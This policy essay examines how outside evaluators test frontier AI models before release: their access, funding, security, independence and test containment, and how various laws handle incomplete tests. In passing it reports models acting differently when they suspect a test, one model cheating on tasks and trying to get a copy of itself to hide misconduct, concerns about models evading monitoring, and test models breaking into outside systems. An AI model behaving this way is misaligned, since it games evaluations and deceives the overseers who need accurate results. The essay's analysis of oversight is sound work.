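At level 1, evaluators learn only from the requests they think of. The probabilities available at level 2 let them learn more from each request. Suppose a model chooses the right answer to a multiple-choice question 60% of the time. A tester who asks it 100 times and counts the right answers can estimate that rate to within about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. With access to the probabilities, the tester can see the 60% after asking once. The probabilities save fewer requests when a model reasons at length before answering, because the probability of each answer then depends on the reasoning. Further training may help in a different way, by removing a reluctance that was hiding an ability.

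*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and the AI auditing institute AVERI, argues that outside evaluators need deeper access to models. Its main reason is that a model may suspect it is being tested (evaluation awareness), which can make its good behaviour in the test uninformative. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When it removed passages in which the model suspected a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When it inserted such passages in other runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Testers who could only send requests and read the answers could not have run this experiment.

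Apollo also cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model's written reasoning mentioned being tested 0.8% of the time, but methods that read its internal activity found signs that it was aware of being tested 6.5% of the time. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to see that activity too, and to be able to suppress the internal signals of awareness if the developer can do so in its own tests. In general, it wants outside evaluators to have whatever the developer's own testers have, unless the developer can show that the outsiders do not need it.

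The o3 experiment is good evidence for letting evaluators edit a model's reasoning, but the evidence for the larger request, access to everything inside the model, is weaker. According to Charnock and colleagues, as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried methods that need full access on a model whose files were private, so the results came from freely downloadable models and from developers' own work. Apollo also has an interest in the matter, because testing for deception is its speciality. Still, its proposal for equal access is reasonable even if the newest methods prove disappointing, because outsiders can't check a developer's result without the means the developer used to get it.

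Developers have begun to give outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but wrote that the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Both companies made these commitments voluntarily, and a law could make them mandatory.

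Researchers who have no agreement with a developer face a different obstacle. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven developers and found that none fully protected independent researchers who tested its products in good faith. The leading companies' terms of service prohibited such work, so a researcher who tried to jailbreak a model in order to report the flaw risked a ban or a lawsuit. The paper proposes a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish good-faith research. A legislature could create one by statute at little cost. It would mainly help researchers find flaws after release, since those without an agreement cannot access a model before then.

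More access does not guarantee a usable result, which is the theme of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, a version with fewer restrictions, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting it up. METR tried to estimate the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that Sol could complete half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, and the answer depended on how METR treated the cheating:

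| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range in which the tests are reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of these figures robust, but it concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

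### Information about the model

As METR's conclusion about Sol shows, evaluators may depend on what the developer tells them as well as on what they can observe. Suppose that a model fails a set of questions about dangerous viruses. If the developer says that it removed most papers on the subject from the training data, a lack of knowledge becomes a more likely explanation. If the model has standing instructions to avoid the subject, evaluators can infer little about its knowledge from the failure. Charnock and colleagues add that outsiders can use the results of internal tests to see where their own tests may have gone wrong, and details of the safeguards to see where to attack them.

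METR has tried asking for this information systematically. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered during the evaluation of GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. For Sol, OpenAI also told METR about incidents that occurred while OpenAI's own staff were using the model, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

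METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed these incidents, because a company that catches open misconduct would probably notice worse. It also said it might worry more about a future model with fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to evade the monitoring. Outsiders cannot tell whether a model has improved or become better at hiding misconduct unless they can examine the company's internal systems, which a conventional test before release does not allow.

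The main weakness of a questionnaire is that the evaluator has to trust the answers. A developer might lie, or a busy employee might describe a version of the model that the company has since changed. A statute could help considerably by requiring complete answers and punishing false ones. It could do less about honest mistakes, and evaluators who have only a week may not have time to use the answers.

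Two kinds of information are especially hard to get. Training data is commercially sensitive, and Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any leading developer had disclosed more about it than the lowest level requires. Records of how people use earlier models contain private conversations, so outsiders who want to replay real conversations have had to use public collections such as WildChat. As a compromise, the evaluator could write the test and the developer could run it on the private records, returning only the totals. A law could require this, though someone would still have to check that the developer had run the right test on the right records.

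### Money and staff

IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates CAISI's 2026 budget at about $15 million. That includes up to $10 million that Congress appropriated and half of a $10 million loan that CAISI received from a government technology fund to cover two years. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the whole budget would pay for about 43 of them, with nothing left for computers or contractors.

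IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for basic work and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it, including monitoring foreign models and helping to set international standards. Jay Obernolte, a Republican in the House of Representatives, has sponsored a bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

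Computing could take a growing share of any such budget. IFP allows 8% of the cost of staff and overheads for it, which comes to a little under $6 million in the $84 million plan. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, one attempt with the 100 million tokens that UK AISI allowed in its network test costs $500. A test with 100 such tasks and ten attempts at each costs

100 × 10 × $500 = $500,000

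for one model, so a dozen models would use up the year's allowance. A developer can remove this cost by letting evaluators use its model free of charge, but it then also decides how much testing they can afford.

Good test material can be expensive too. If a software flaw is already public, a model may have learned about it in training, so exploiting it shows less about the model's skill. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished flaws. Canal said his company would have to buy the flaws on the market for exploits at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. Buying them would also fund a market that supplies attackers, and the testers would have to decide how long to keep each flaw from the people who could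 fix it.

Even with a larger budget, CAISI would have trouble hiring. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told a House committee in July that people able to test AI models can easily earn more at private companies, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He suggested bringing them in temporarily. Turnover in the centre's leadership probably makes hiring harder too. Its director was out within days of starting in April, and his successor resigned after a few months, the Associated Press reports.

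A duty to test would at first worsen the shortage of evaluators, because the number of models needing evaluation would rise before the number of evaluators did. A statute could raise money by charging developers a fee for each evaluation, as the US government does for new drugs, but training people would take longer. Until there are enough evaluators, a government might do better to require thorough tests of the few most capable models than quick tests of every model.

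### Security

Developers have reason to be careful about who gets access to their models. A leading model is very valuable to rival companies and foreign governments, and the version evaluators most need, the one without safeguards, is the one criminals would most want. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines these risks, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It was written for RUSI, a British defence research institute, in a project that Google supported.

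The risks Hurel and colleagues list in giving outside evaluators access to a model include stealing it, learning enough about its training to build a similar one, tampering with it, and finding ways around its safeguards. Information can also leak by accident, and an attacker may steal an evaluator's password or use an account that somebody forgot to close. They rate the ability to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous form of access and ordinary requests as one of the least dangerous. Even ordinary requests carry some risk, because enough answers from one model can help train another.

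These ratings come more from expert judgement than from a record of evaluators causing harm, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Most of the real incidents they describe did not involve evaluators. The closest case is the leak of LLaMA, whose files Meta had sent to approved researchers. An evaluator who works through the developer's servers never holds the files, so they could not leak in the same way.

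Such a tester could still learn trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and that people who evaluate several companies' models may unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to another. A small nonprofit with accounts at several leading developers would also be an attractive target for spies, because it might be easier to break into than any of the developers.

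Hurel and colleagues recommend vetting evaluators, giving them only the access each test requires, and making accounts expire automatically. The most sensitive work would take place in closed computing environments from which nobody can copy the model. For some dangerous subjects, they would also make access depend on an evaluator's clearance, which private testers may lack. Charnock and colleagues think measures like these make level 2 access practical now, without significant security risks.

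Security concerns therefore justify setting conditions on access more than refusing it. Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for what evaluators must do, so each developer can set its own conditions, and an evaluator may have to meet several different sets. A law could establish one standard and a way for private testers to obtain clearances. Complying would cost evaluators money, and a strict standard might leave only a few large firms able to do the work.

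### Independence

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes short testing periods and limited access to this. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report risks losing access to the next model, and that risk can affect how evaluators write even if nobody makes a threat.

METR was unusually open about the restrictions on its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that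 the public could rely on, although it considered the work "an excellent step forward".

Companies set different terms for outside evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, OpenAI let evaluators publish without its approval if they had tested the released model independently. This permission does not cover findings about versions without safeguards, which the public never gets. Google DeepMind paid its testers for their time and let them choose their methods, but it did not name them, and its own staff rated how serious the results were and wrote the reports.

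Evaluators paid by the developer they evaluate face a problem familiar from auditing. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would fail this standard. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asking who would pay for the evaluators' work and what business model could support them. If developers paid fees into a common fund, they would still finance the evaluations, but no single developer could reward an evaluator for a lenient report.

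Evaluators also depend on the developer's staff to tell them where to look. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and the public evidence does not settle it. Balesni also said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will hear less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

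Government evaluators do not need a developer's money, but they have political superiors. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House to ask about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders were being asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there, a move that a White House official attributed to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move might bring the centre more influence and money, but it might also make it easier to suppress an unwelcome finding about a favoured company or to exaggerate one about a company out of favour.

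Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that establishing the centre in law would help insulate it from political influence and make it harder to abolish. But the law would protect the centre's independence less than its existence if officials could still choose its head freely and withhold its reports.

A statute could give private evaluators a right to publish their conclusions, let the developer remove only trade secrets and dangerous details, and protect employees who answer the evaluators' questions. It could also bar a developer from dropping an evaluator over an unfavorable report. Because these rules govern conduct, legislators could adopt them before better tests exist.

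### Danger during the test

After OpenAI models under test breached Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet.

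To test a model's hacking skill, testers remove its safeguards, give it tools and encourage it to try hard. These conditions make the test informative, but they also make it dangerous. If the model can reach a real network, its instructions may be all that keeps it from attacking one, and the risk is greater if testers have wrongly told it that its environment is simulated. Containment should therefore not depend on the model's understanding or good behaviour. Someone other than the person who set up the test should also check that the connection to the outside is closed.

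Some tasks need the internet, so testers who close the connection must build an imitation of it. A model may detect that the imitation is incomplete, and the testers may then learn less about how it would behave in the real world. They can compromise by allowing a few monitored connections, but the model could escape through any of them.

Compulsory outside testing would increase the number of places where people run dangerous models. Suppose that five evaluators test a model and each has an independent 1% chance of letting it reach a real system. The chance that at least one does so is

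1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%.

A developer can reduce this risk by having everyone test on its own computers. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tightened isolation, encrypted saved versions of the model and monitored everything the model did, including its reasoning. Few nonprofits could match these measures. But evaluators who work inside the developer's system can use only the tools the developer allows, and the developer may be able to watch what they do.

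FedScoop reports that Obernolte cited the Hugging Face attack to show how urgent CAISI's work was. A better-funded CAISI would not have prevented the attack by testing finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the incident arose much earlier in development. It concludes that evaluators need to work inside the company with an employee's access, a role Apollo has been taking steps to fill. But an embedded evaluator would have had to examine OpenAI's test setup as well as the model to foresee the danger.

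A law could set minimum containment standards, require prompt reports of any escape, and specify who pays when a test harms a third party. Without a rule on who pays, a small evaluator might refuse to run the most dangerous tests for fear of a lawsuit that would ruin it.

### Which obstacles law, money and science could remove

A statute could remove the obstacles that exist because developers can refuse evaluators' requests. These include very short testing periods, limits on connections to the model, withheld model versions, unanswered questions and developers' control over what evaluators publish. It could also protect independent researchers and employees who speak to evaluators. Developers already give some evaluators most of the access and freedom that such a law would require, which suggests that a general duty to provide them would be practical. That duty would matter most for companies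 that now admit no outside evaluators.

Money could pay for computing, unpublished software flaws, secure facilities and more staff. If it came from a government or a common fund, it would also make evaluators less dependent on the firms they test. Staff take the longest to obtain. If a law gave evaluators four weeks with every new model before there were enough staff to do the testing, much of that time would be wasted.

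Even with time and access, evaluators sometimes cannot interpret what they see without better science. METR's figures for Sol are the clearest case, because another month with the same tasks would not have settled how to count the cheating. Researchers also need more reliable ways to read a model's internal activity, to tell whether it is deliberately underperforming, and to contain it during a test. Time, access and money would help them develop these methods, but a legislature cannot dictate when they will succeed.

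## What a law can require when tests are incomplete

A regulator can forbid the sale of a drug partly because a drug is a definite product made by a known company, researchers can measure its main dangers, and officials can follow the trials. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) listed conditions of this kind and asked how far advanced AI meets them. They concluded that the conditions for effective approval regulation might not exist yet, but insisted that this did not prove such regulation impossible.

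In their account, the regulator's veto leads a firm to test better. A regulator usually demands stronger evidence than the firm would want for its own purposes, so the firm runs more tests and follows the regulator's methods more closely. A firm that expects to seek approval for other products also has a reason to keep the regulator's good opinion. A law that requires tests but gives the regulator no veto has to create these incentives in another way, for instance through fines.

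### Conditions that medicine meets

A drug regulator approves a molecule, which stays the same after approval, but what an AI regulator would approve is much less clear. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards. If a law counted them as one product, approval of the public version would also cover the more dangerous one. If it counted every change of safeguards as a new product, Anthropic would have needed new approval for the classifier it trained in June to block Amazon's jailbreak.

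Legislators have mostly defined the product by the computing power used in training. California, New York and Illinois all set the line at 10²⁶ operations and the European Union at 10²⁵, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Computing power is easy to count but only loosely related to danger. Suppose that a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and then improves it cheaply with better tools, for a gain equal to five times the training. The model now performs like one trained with

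5 × 3 × 10²⁵ = 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations,

but it stays below the American line because the developer never used that much computing power.

It is just as hard to define which later changes to a model should require a new report. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require one after a "substantial modification", such as publishing the model's files or adding a feature. But a change counts as substantial only if it requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and a developer may not know that until it has done the assessment. Under the bill, a Commerce Department official would write the criteria.

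AI is more like medicine in that a regulator can identify the firms involved. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best when a few large companies dominate an industry, and only a few can afford to train a leading model. Approval is less suited to people who download a model and retrain it, since nobody knows who they all are. It is also somewhat less suited to companies that build products on someone else's model, because they may change the model's risks without having the information to test it properly.

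Measuring the danger is harder, and Carpenter and Ezell call this perhaps the most important obstacle. Drug researchers know that many drugs strain the liver, they have standard measures of liver damage, and their trials are often large enough to estimate how often it occurs. AI researchers have no established indicators of catastrophic risk, and replaying past conversations helps only with ordinary failures. Red-teaming tends to cover dangers that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that American regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

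In some fields of medicine, the FDA approves most new drugs on surrogate endpoints, which are early signs, such as tumour growth, that stand in for survival or health. A capture-the-flag score is also a surrogate, because it stands in for success at a real attack. Doctors can later check whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, but there is no series of AI catastrophes against which to check a hacking score.

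A company must also register a drug with the FDA before it starts human trials, so officials know about the trials. An AI company doesn't have to tell anyone outside that it has run a test, and it could repeat one until it liked the result. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with banking, where American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. Even in medicine, regulators see less after approval. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, the manufacturers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. If a law let companies release AI models on a promise of later testing, some of those promises would probably go unfulfilled too.

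The last condition is that nobody can easily develop a product in secret. Large training runs need large data centres, and Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the companies renting out computing power could notice these runs. But a developer may then use the finished model internally for months. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they build or operate a frontier model, but the statement would identify the company, its owners and its contacts, not its models. Officials would learn more from a separate duty to report every three months on the risks of internal use.

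The US government gradually gained the power to block drugs from sale. In 1906, Congress let it inspect and remove drugs already on the market. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and in 1962 Congress began requiring manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked. Carpenter and Ezell think regulators could likewise learn from lighter AI rules how to design stricter ones. They also acknowledge a risk in waiting, since the first severe harm from AI may be hard to recover from.

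### The rules side by side

No American law currently requires an AI model to pass a government test before release. The table lists the main rules and proposals as of early December 2026.

| Rule and status | Who tests | Access and time | What counts as passing | If the result is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, in force | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Usually at least 20 business days | Risk is acceptable by the developer's criteria, with a safety margin | The margin has to cover the doubt |
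| California's SB 53, in force; New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developer | No outside access required | No pass mark | Developer decides |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027, with audits from 2028 | Developer, with a yearly outside audit | The audit follows the calendar, not each release | Developer kept to its own plan | Developer decides |
| China's security assessment, in force | Developer or a firm it hires, then officials | Before public launch | Set percentages of acceptable answers and refusals | Officials can withhold registration |
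| US order of June 2026, voluntary | Government | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No pass mark | Developer decides |
| White House accord of September 2026, voluntary | Company team and external auditor | Company and auditor agree | Controls work as intended | Company decides |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Developer; for the largest, also a licensed verifier | All information reasonably necessary; a report at least every six months | Expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Release goes ahead unless the Commerce Secretary intervenes |
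| American AI Security Act, a bill | National Security Agency | 30 days, extendable once by 30 | Developer carries out the agency's recommendations | The agency decides, but a late review allows release |

### Holding developers to their own plans

The three state laws all require developers to write and publish a safety framework, an approach around which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees an emerging consensus. In Illinois, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework must state the thresholds at which the developer would consider a capability potentially catastrophic and the measures it would then take. Before or at release, the developer must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and states the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and a developer that used none can lawfully say so.

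These laws in effect require developers to test their models, but mostly leave the thresholds and methods to each developer, which is then legally bound by its choices. Legislators therefore don't have to predict which tests will matter in three years. But a company with a demanding framework takes on more legal risk than a company with a vague one, so the laws give companies a reason to promise less.

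New York nearly went further. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, in effect requiring models to pass testing. The governor and legislative leaders then negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and that KPMG (2026) describes as aligning many of the provisions with California's. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits after heavy industry influence.

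Illinois kept the audit requirement, and when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, it became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company complied with its own standards. This is possible even when nobody knows everything the model can do, because records can show whether the company ran the tests it promised. But if the company's plan calls for only one afternoon of testing, the auditor can confirm that the testing took place without judging whether it was enough.

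### Europe's safety margin

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the serious risks they find. The voluntary Code of Practice gives the details, and a developer that does not sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Under the Code, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept and proceeds only if the model stays within that limit. It must also leave a safety margin for what it does not know, including abilities that tests failed to bring out and improvements that people make after release. The Code thus requires the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues proposed. Developers must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. The European Commission's AI Office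 receives a full or interim report by the time of release but does not have to approve it.

The Code comes closer than the American state laws to requiring developers to account for what they do not know about their models. Its weakness is that developers must judge how large a safety margin to leave. A developer that does not know what its tests missed can hardly calculate the right margin, and one under commercial pressure will be tempted to choose a small one. The Commission can question that choice, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers, evaluate models itself, and order developers to restrict or withdraw them.

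### China's pass mark

China already has something close to approval regulation for chatbots. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for public services that could influence opinion. The measures do not cover research or internal use. The developer or a firm it hires carries out the assessment, and officials review it and may question the model themselves.

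A 2024 technical document, later the basis of a national standard, sets exact pass marks. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, including political subversion, discrimination and breach of privacy. When people check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer.

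A pass mark works here because the thing measured is common and defined in advance. With 1,000 answers and a true rate of 90%, chance alone moves the result by only about

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 1.9 percentage points

at 95% confidence. China's assessment therefore meets Carpenter and Ezell's condition on measurement fairly well, whatever one thinks of the political content of the questions. But a rule that passes a model with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 is of no use against a danger that needs to occur only once, and the pass marks concern what a service tells its users. They do not measure whether the model could break into a computer network. The Chinese case shows that a government can run a compulsory test before launch, and leaves open whether it could do so for the capabilities that worry American and British testers.

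### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

President Trump's order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. It told agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the clause stating that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance.

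The government uses the benchmark to choose which models to examine, but the benchmark measures only hacking ability. A model with an undiscovered ability to design biological viruses could score modestly and never be examined. Any rule that uses a capability test to decide which models need testing has this problem. A threshold based on computing power is crude, but it applies before anyone knows what a model can do.

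The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September covers company controls more than models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to have the team and the auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

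Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore hire its own auditor to apply its own standard, and two clean audits may mean different things. Trump called the accord morally binding. The accord says that writing its measures into law may eventually make sense, so its main value may be as a trial of arrangements that Congress could later require.

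### Licensed verifiers

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the CAISI bill, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with cosponsors from both parties. The act would override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the act was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

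The duties it imposes grow with the size of the company. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model by the time of release. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it followed that framework, much as in Illinois. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department has licensed.

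The verifier has a harder task than the auditor because it must judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate. It could demand unredacted records, interviews with staff and access to systems, and would have to report any limits on what it could examine. It would cover models in internal use as well as those on sale, and report at least every six months. If it concluded that new information or an "emergent" capability undermined an earlier favourable finding, it would have to report this within seven days. The drafters evidently expected verifiers to learn of some abilities only after making a finding.

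The standard that the verifier applies asks for more than present tests can supply. Precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. If B is the benefit, H the harm of a catastrophe and p its probability, the model passes when

B > p × H, or p < B/H.

Suppose releasing a model would bring a benefit of $50 billion but could cause $5 trillion in harm. The expected harm is less than the benefit only if p, the probability of that harm, is below 1%. A verifier that can only narrow p to between 0.1% and 5% cannot determine whether the model passes.

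The bill gives verifiers a strong reason to report a problem when they have such doubts. They would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. But the department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended a suitable remedy. Verifiers are therefore safest listing every weakness they can think of, which could make the serious ones harder to notice.

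A bad report would not by itself stop a release. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or planned to do in response, and the verifier would send its opinion of that answer to the Commerce Department. The text sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation, but it requires the department to write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory. Fines for breaking the procedures could reach $1 million per violation per day. For a company that barely qualified as very large, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, the maximum fine for one violation would be about 22% of daily revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, it would be less than 1%.

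A separate part of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless renewed. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the provisional order. Unlike a regime that requires approval before release, this one would leave a model on the market until the Secretary could justify removing it.

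The bill would also make these orders the federal government's only way to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would address much of what critics disliked about the improvised action against Fable 5, though officials could still try to use other grounds, such as ordinary trade controls.

### A review with a deadline

Among current federal proposals, Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act comes closest to requiring models to pass a test. He introduced it on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) each covered model before its first release, and again before releasing a substantially modified version, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical,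 biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 working days, about the period that the European Code treats as normal. The deadline protects developers from a regulator that never decides, which was the chief complaint about drug approval. It also makes the strength of the law depend on the number of testers. Suppose that developers submit 30 models and major updates a year, and that each takes 30 days to review. On average the agency would have

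30 × 30/365 = 2.5

reviews under way at once, or 5 if it extended every one. If it had enough specialists for only two at a time, it could complete about 24 a year, and some six models would reach the public because nobody had finished testing them.

Congress could prevent this by paying for enough staff, or by letting the agency choose the most worrying models to review and waive the rest. If a late review blocked release instead, the government would have less reason to hurry, and an unfriendly official could stop a company by doing nothing. Under either rule, the law would also need to pause the review deadline while a developer was slow to provide a working connection or answer questions.

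### One model under every rule

Suppose a very large developer finishes a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The model fails every dangerous task in every existing test, and its safeguards hold. Nobody knows that the model can work out how to disrupt the control software of water-treatment plants if someone connects it to a simulator of such a plant. No existing test includes one.

In California and New York, the developer publishes an honest report that it found nothing and releases the model the same day. Illinois also requires an auditor, who later confirms that the company ran the tests it had promised. In China, the model passes if its answers and refusals meet the required percentages. The model scores too low on the hacking benchmark to become a covered model under the June order, so the 30 days of government access never begin. The accord's auditor finds that the company's controls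 work as described.

The European Code gives outside evaluators about four weeks with the model. If they also find nothing, the developer still has to leave a margin for what the tests may have missed, and it might monitor users who ask about industrial software more closely. That could limit the damage later, but it would not prevent the release.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer releases the model with a report, and the verifier may not examine it closely until its next six-monthly assessment. The Secretary has no evidence for an emergency order. It may even be unclear whether the bill covers the danger, because it defines catastrophic risk, as California's law does, as "foreseeable and material". A cyberattack on a water plant is foreseeable in general, so a court would probably not excuse the developer for failing to foresee the method, but a kind of harm that nobody had imagined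 would be a much harder case.

The American AI Security Act is the only one of these rules that would certainly delay this model's release, assuming the review ran in full. It also offers the best chance of finding the hidden ability, because an agency that studies how foreign states attack infrastructure might think to connect the model to a simulator. If it did not, the model would go on sale after a month or two.

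So every rule ultimately allows the release. A stricter law could require the developer to prove that the model had no undiscovered dangerous ability, but no developer could prove it. If 50 models passed every known test and one of them was dangerous, the regulator would have to stop all 50 to stop that one, because the test results would not distinguish it from the others. The power to veto a release adds no protection against a danger that does not show up in the evidence, unless the prospect of a refusal leads somebody to run a better test.

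The rules differ more when the evidence contains a warning. If the same model performs a little better on hacking tasks each time testers give it more computing power, the developer might report that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, as OpenAI did of Astra in August. In California, the developer may publish that statement and release the model anyway, if its own framework allows it. Under the European Code, the doubt should use up the safety margin, and the developer should add safeguards or wait. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would probably report a weakness. The Secretary could issue a provisional order only by determining that the risk was imminent, and the developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" the capability may not establish that. The NSA could recommend that only trusted defenders get the model at first, and under Gottheimer's bill the developer would generally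 have to comply.

OpenAI settled its question about Astra within weeks. A pause of 30 to 60 days suits a case like this, because the missing information can be obtained and somebody is already looking for it. The same pause helps little with the model that has the water-plant ability, because nobody knows what to look for.

### Which mandate survives

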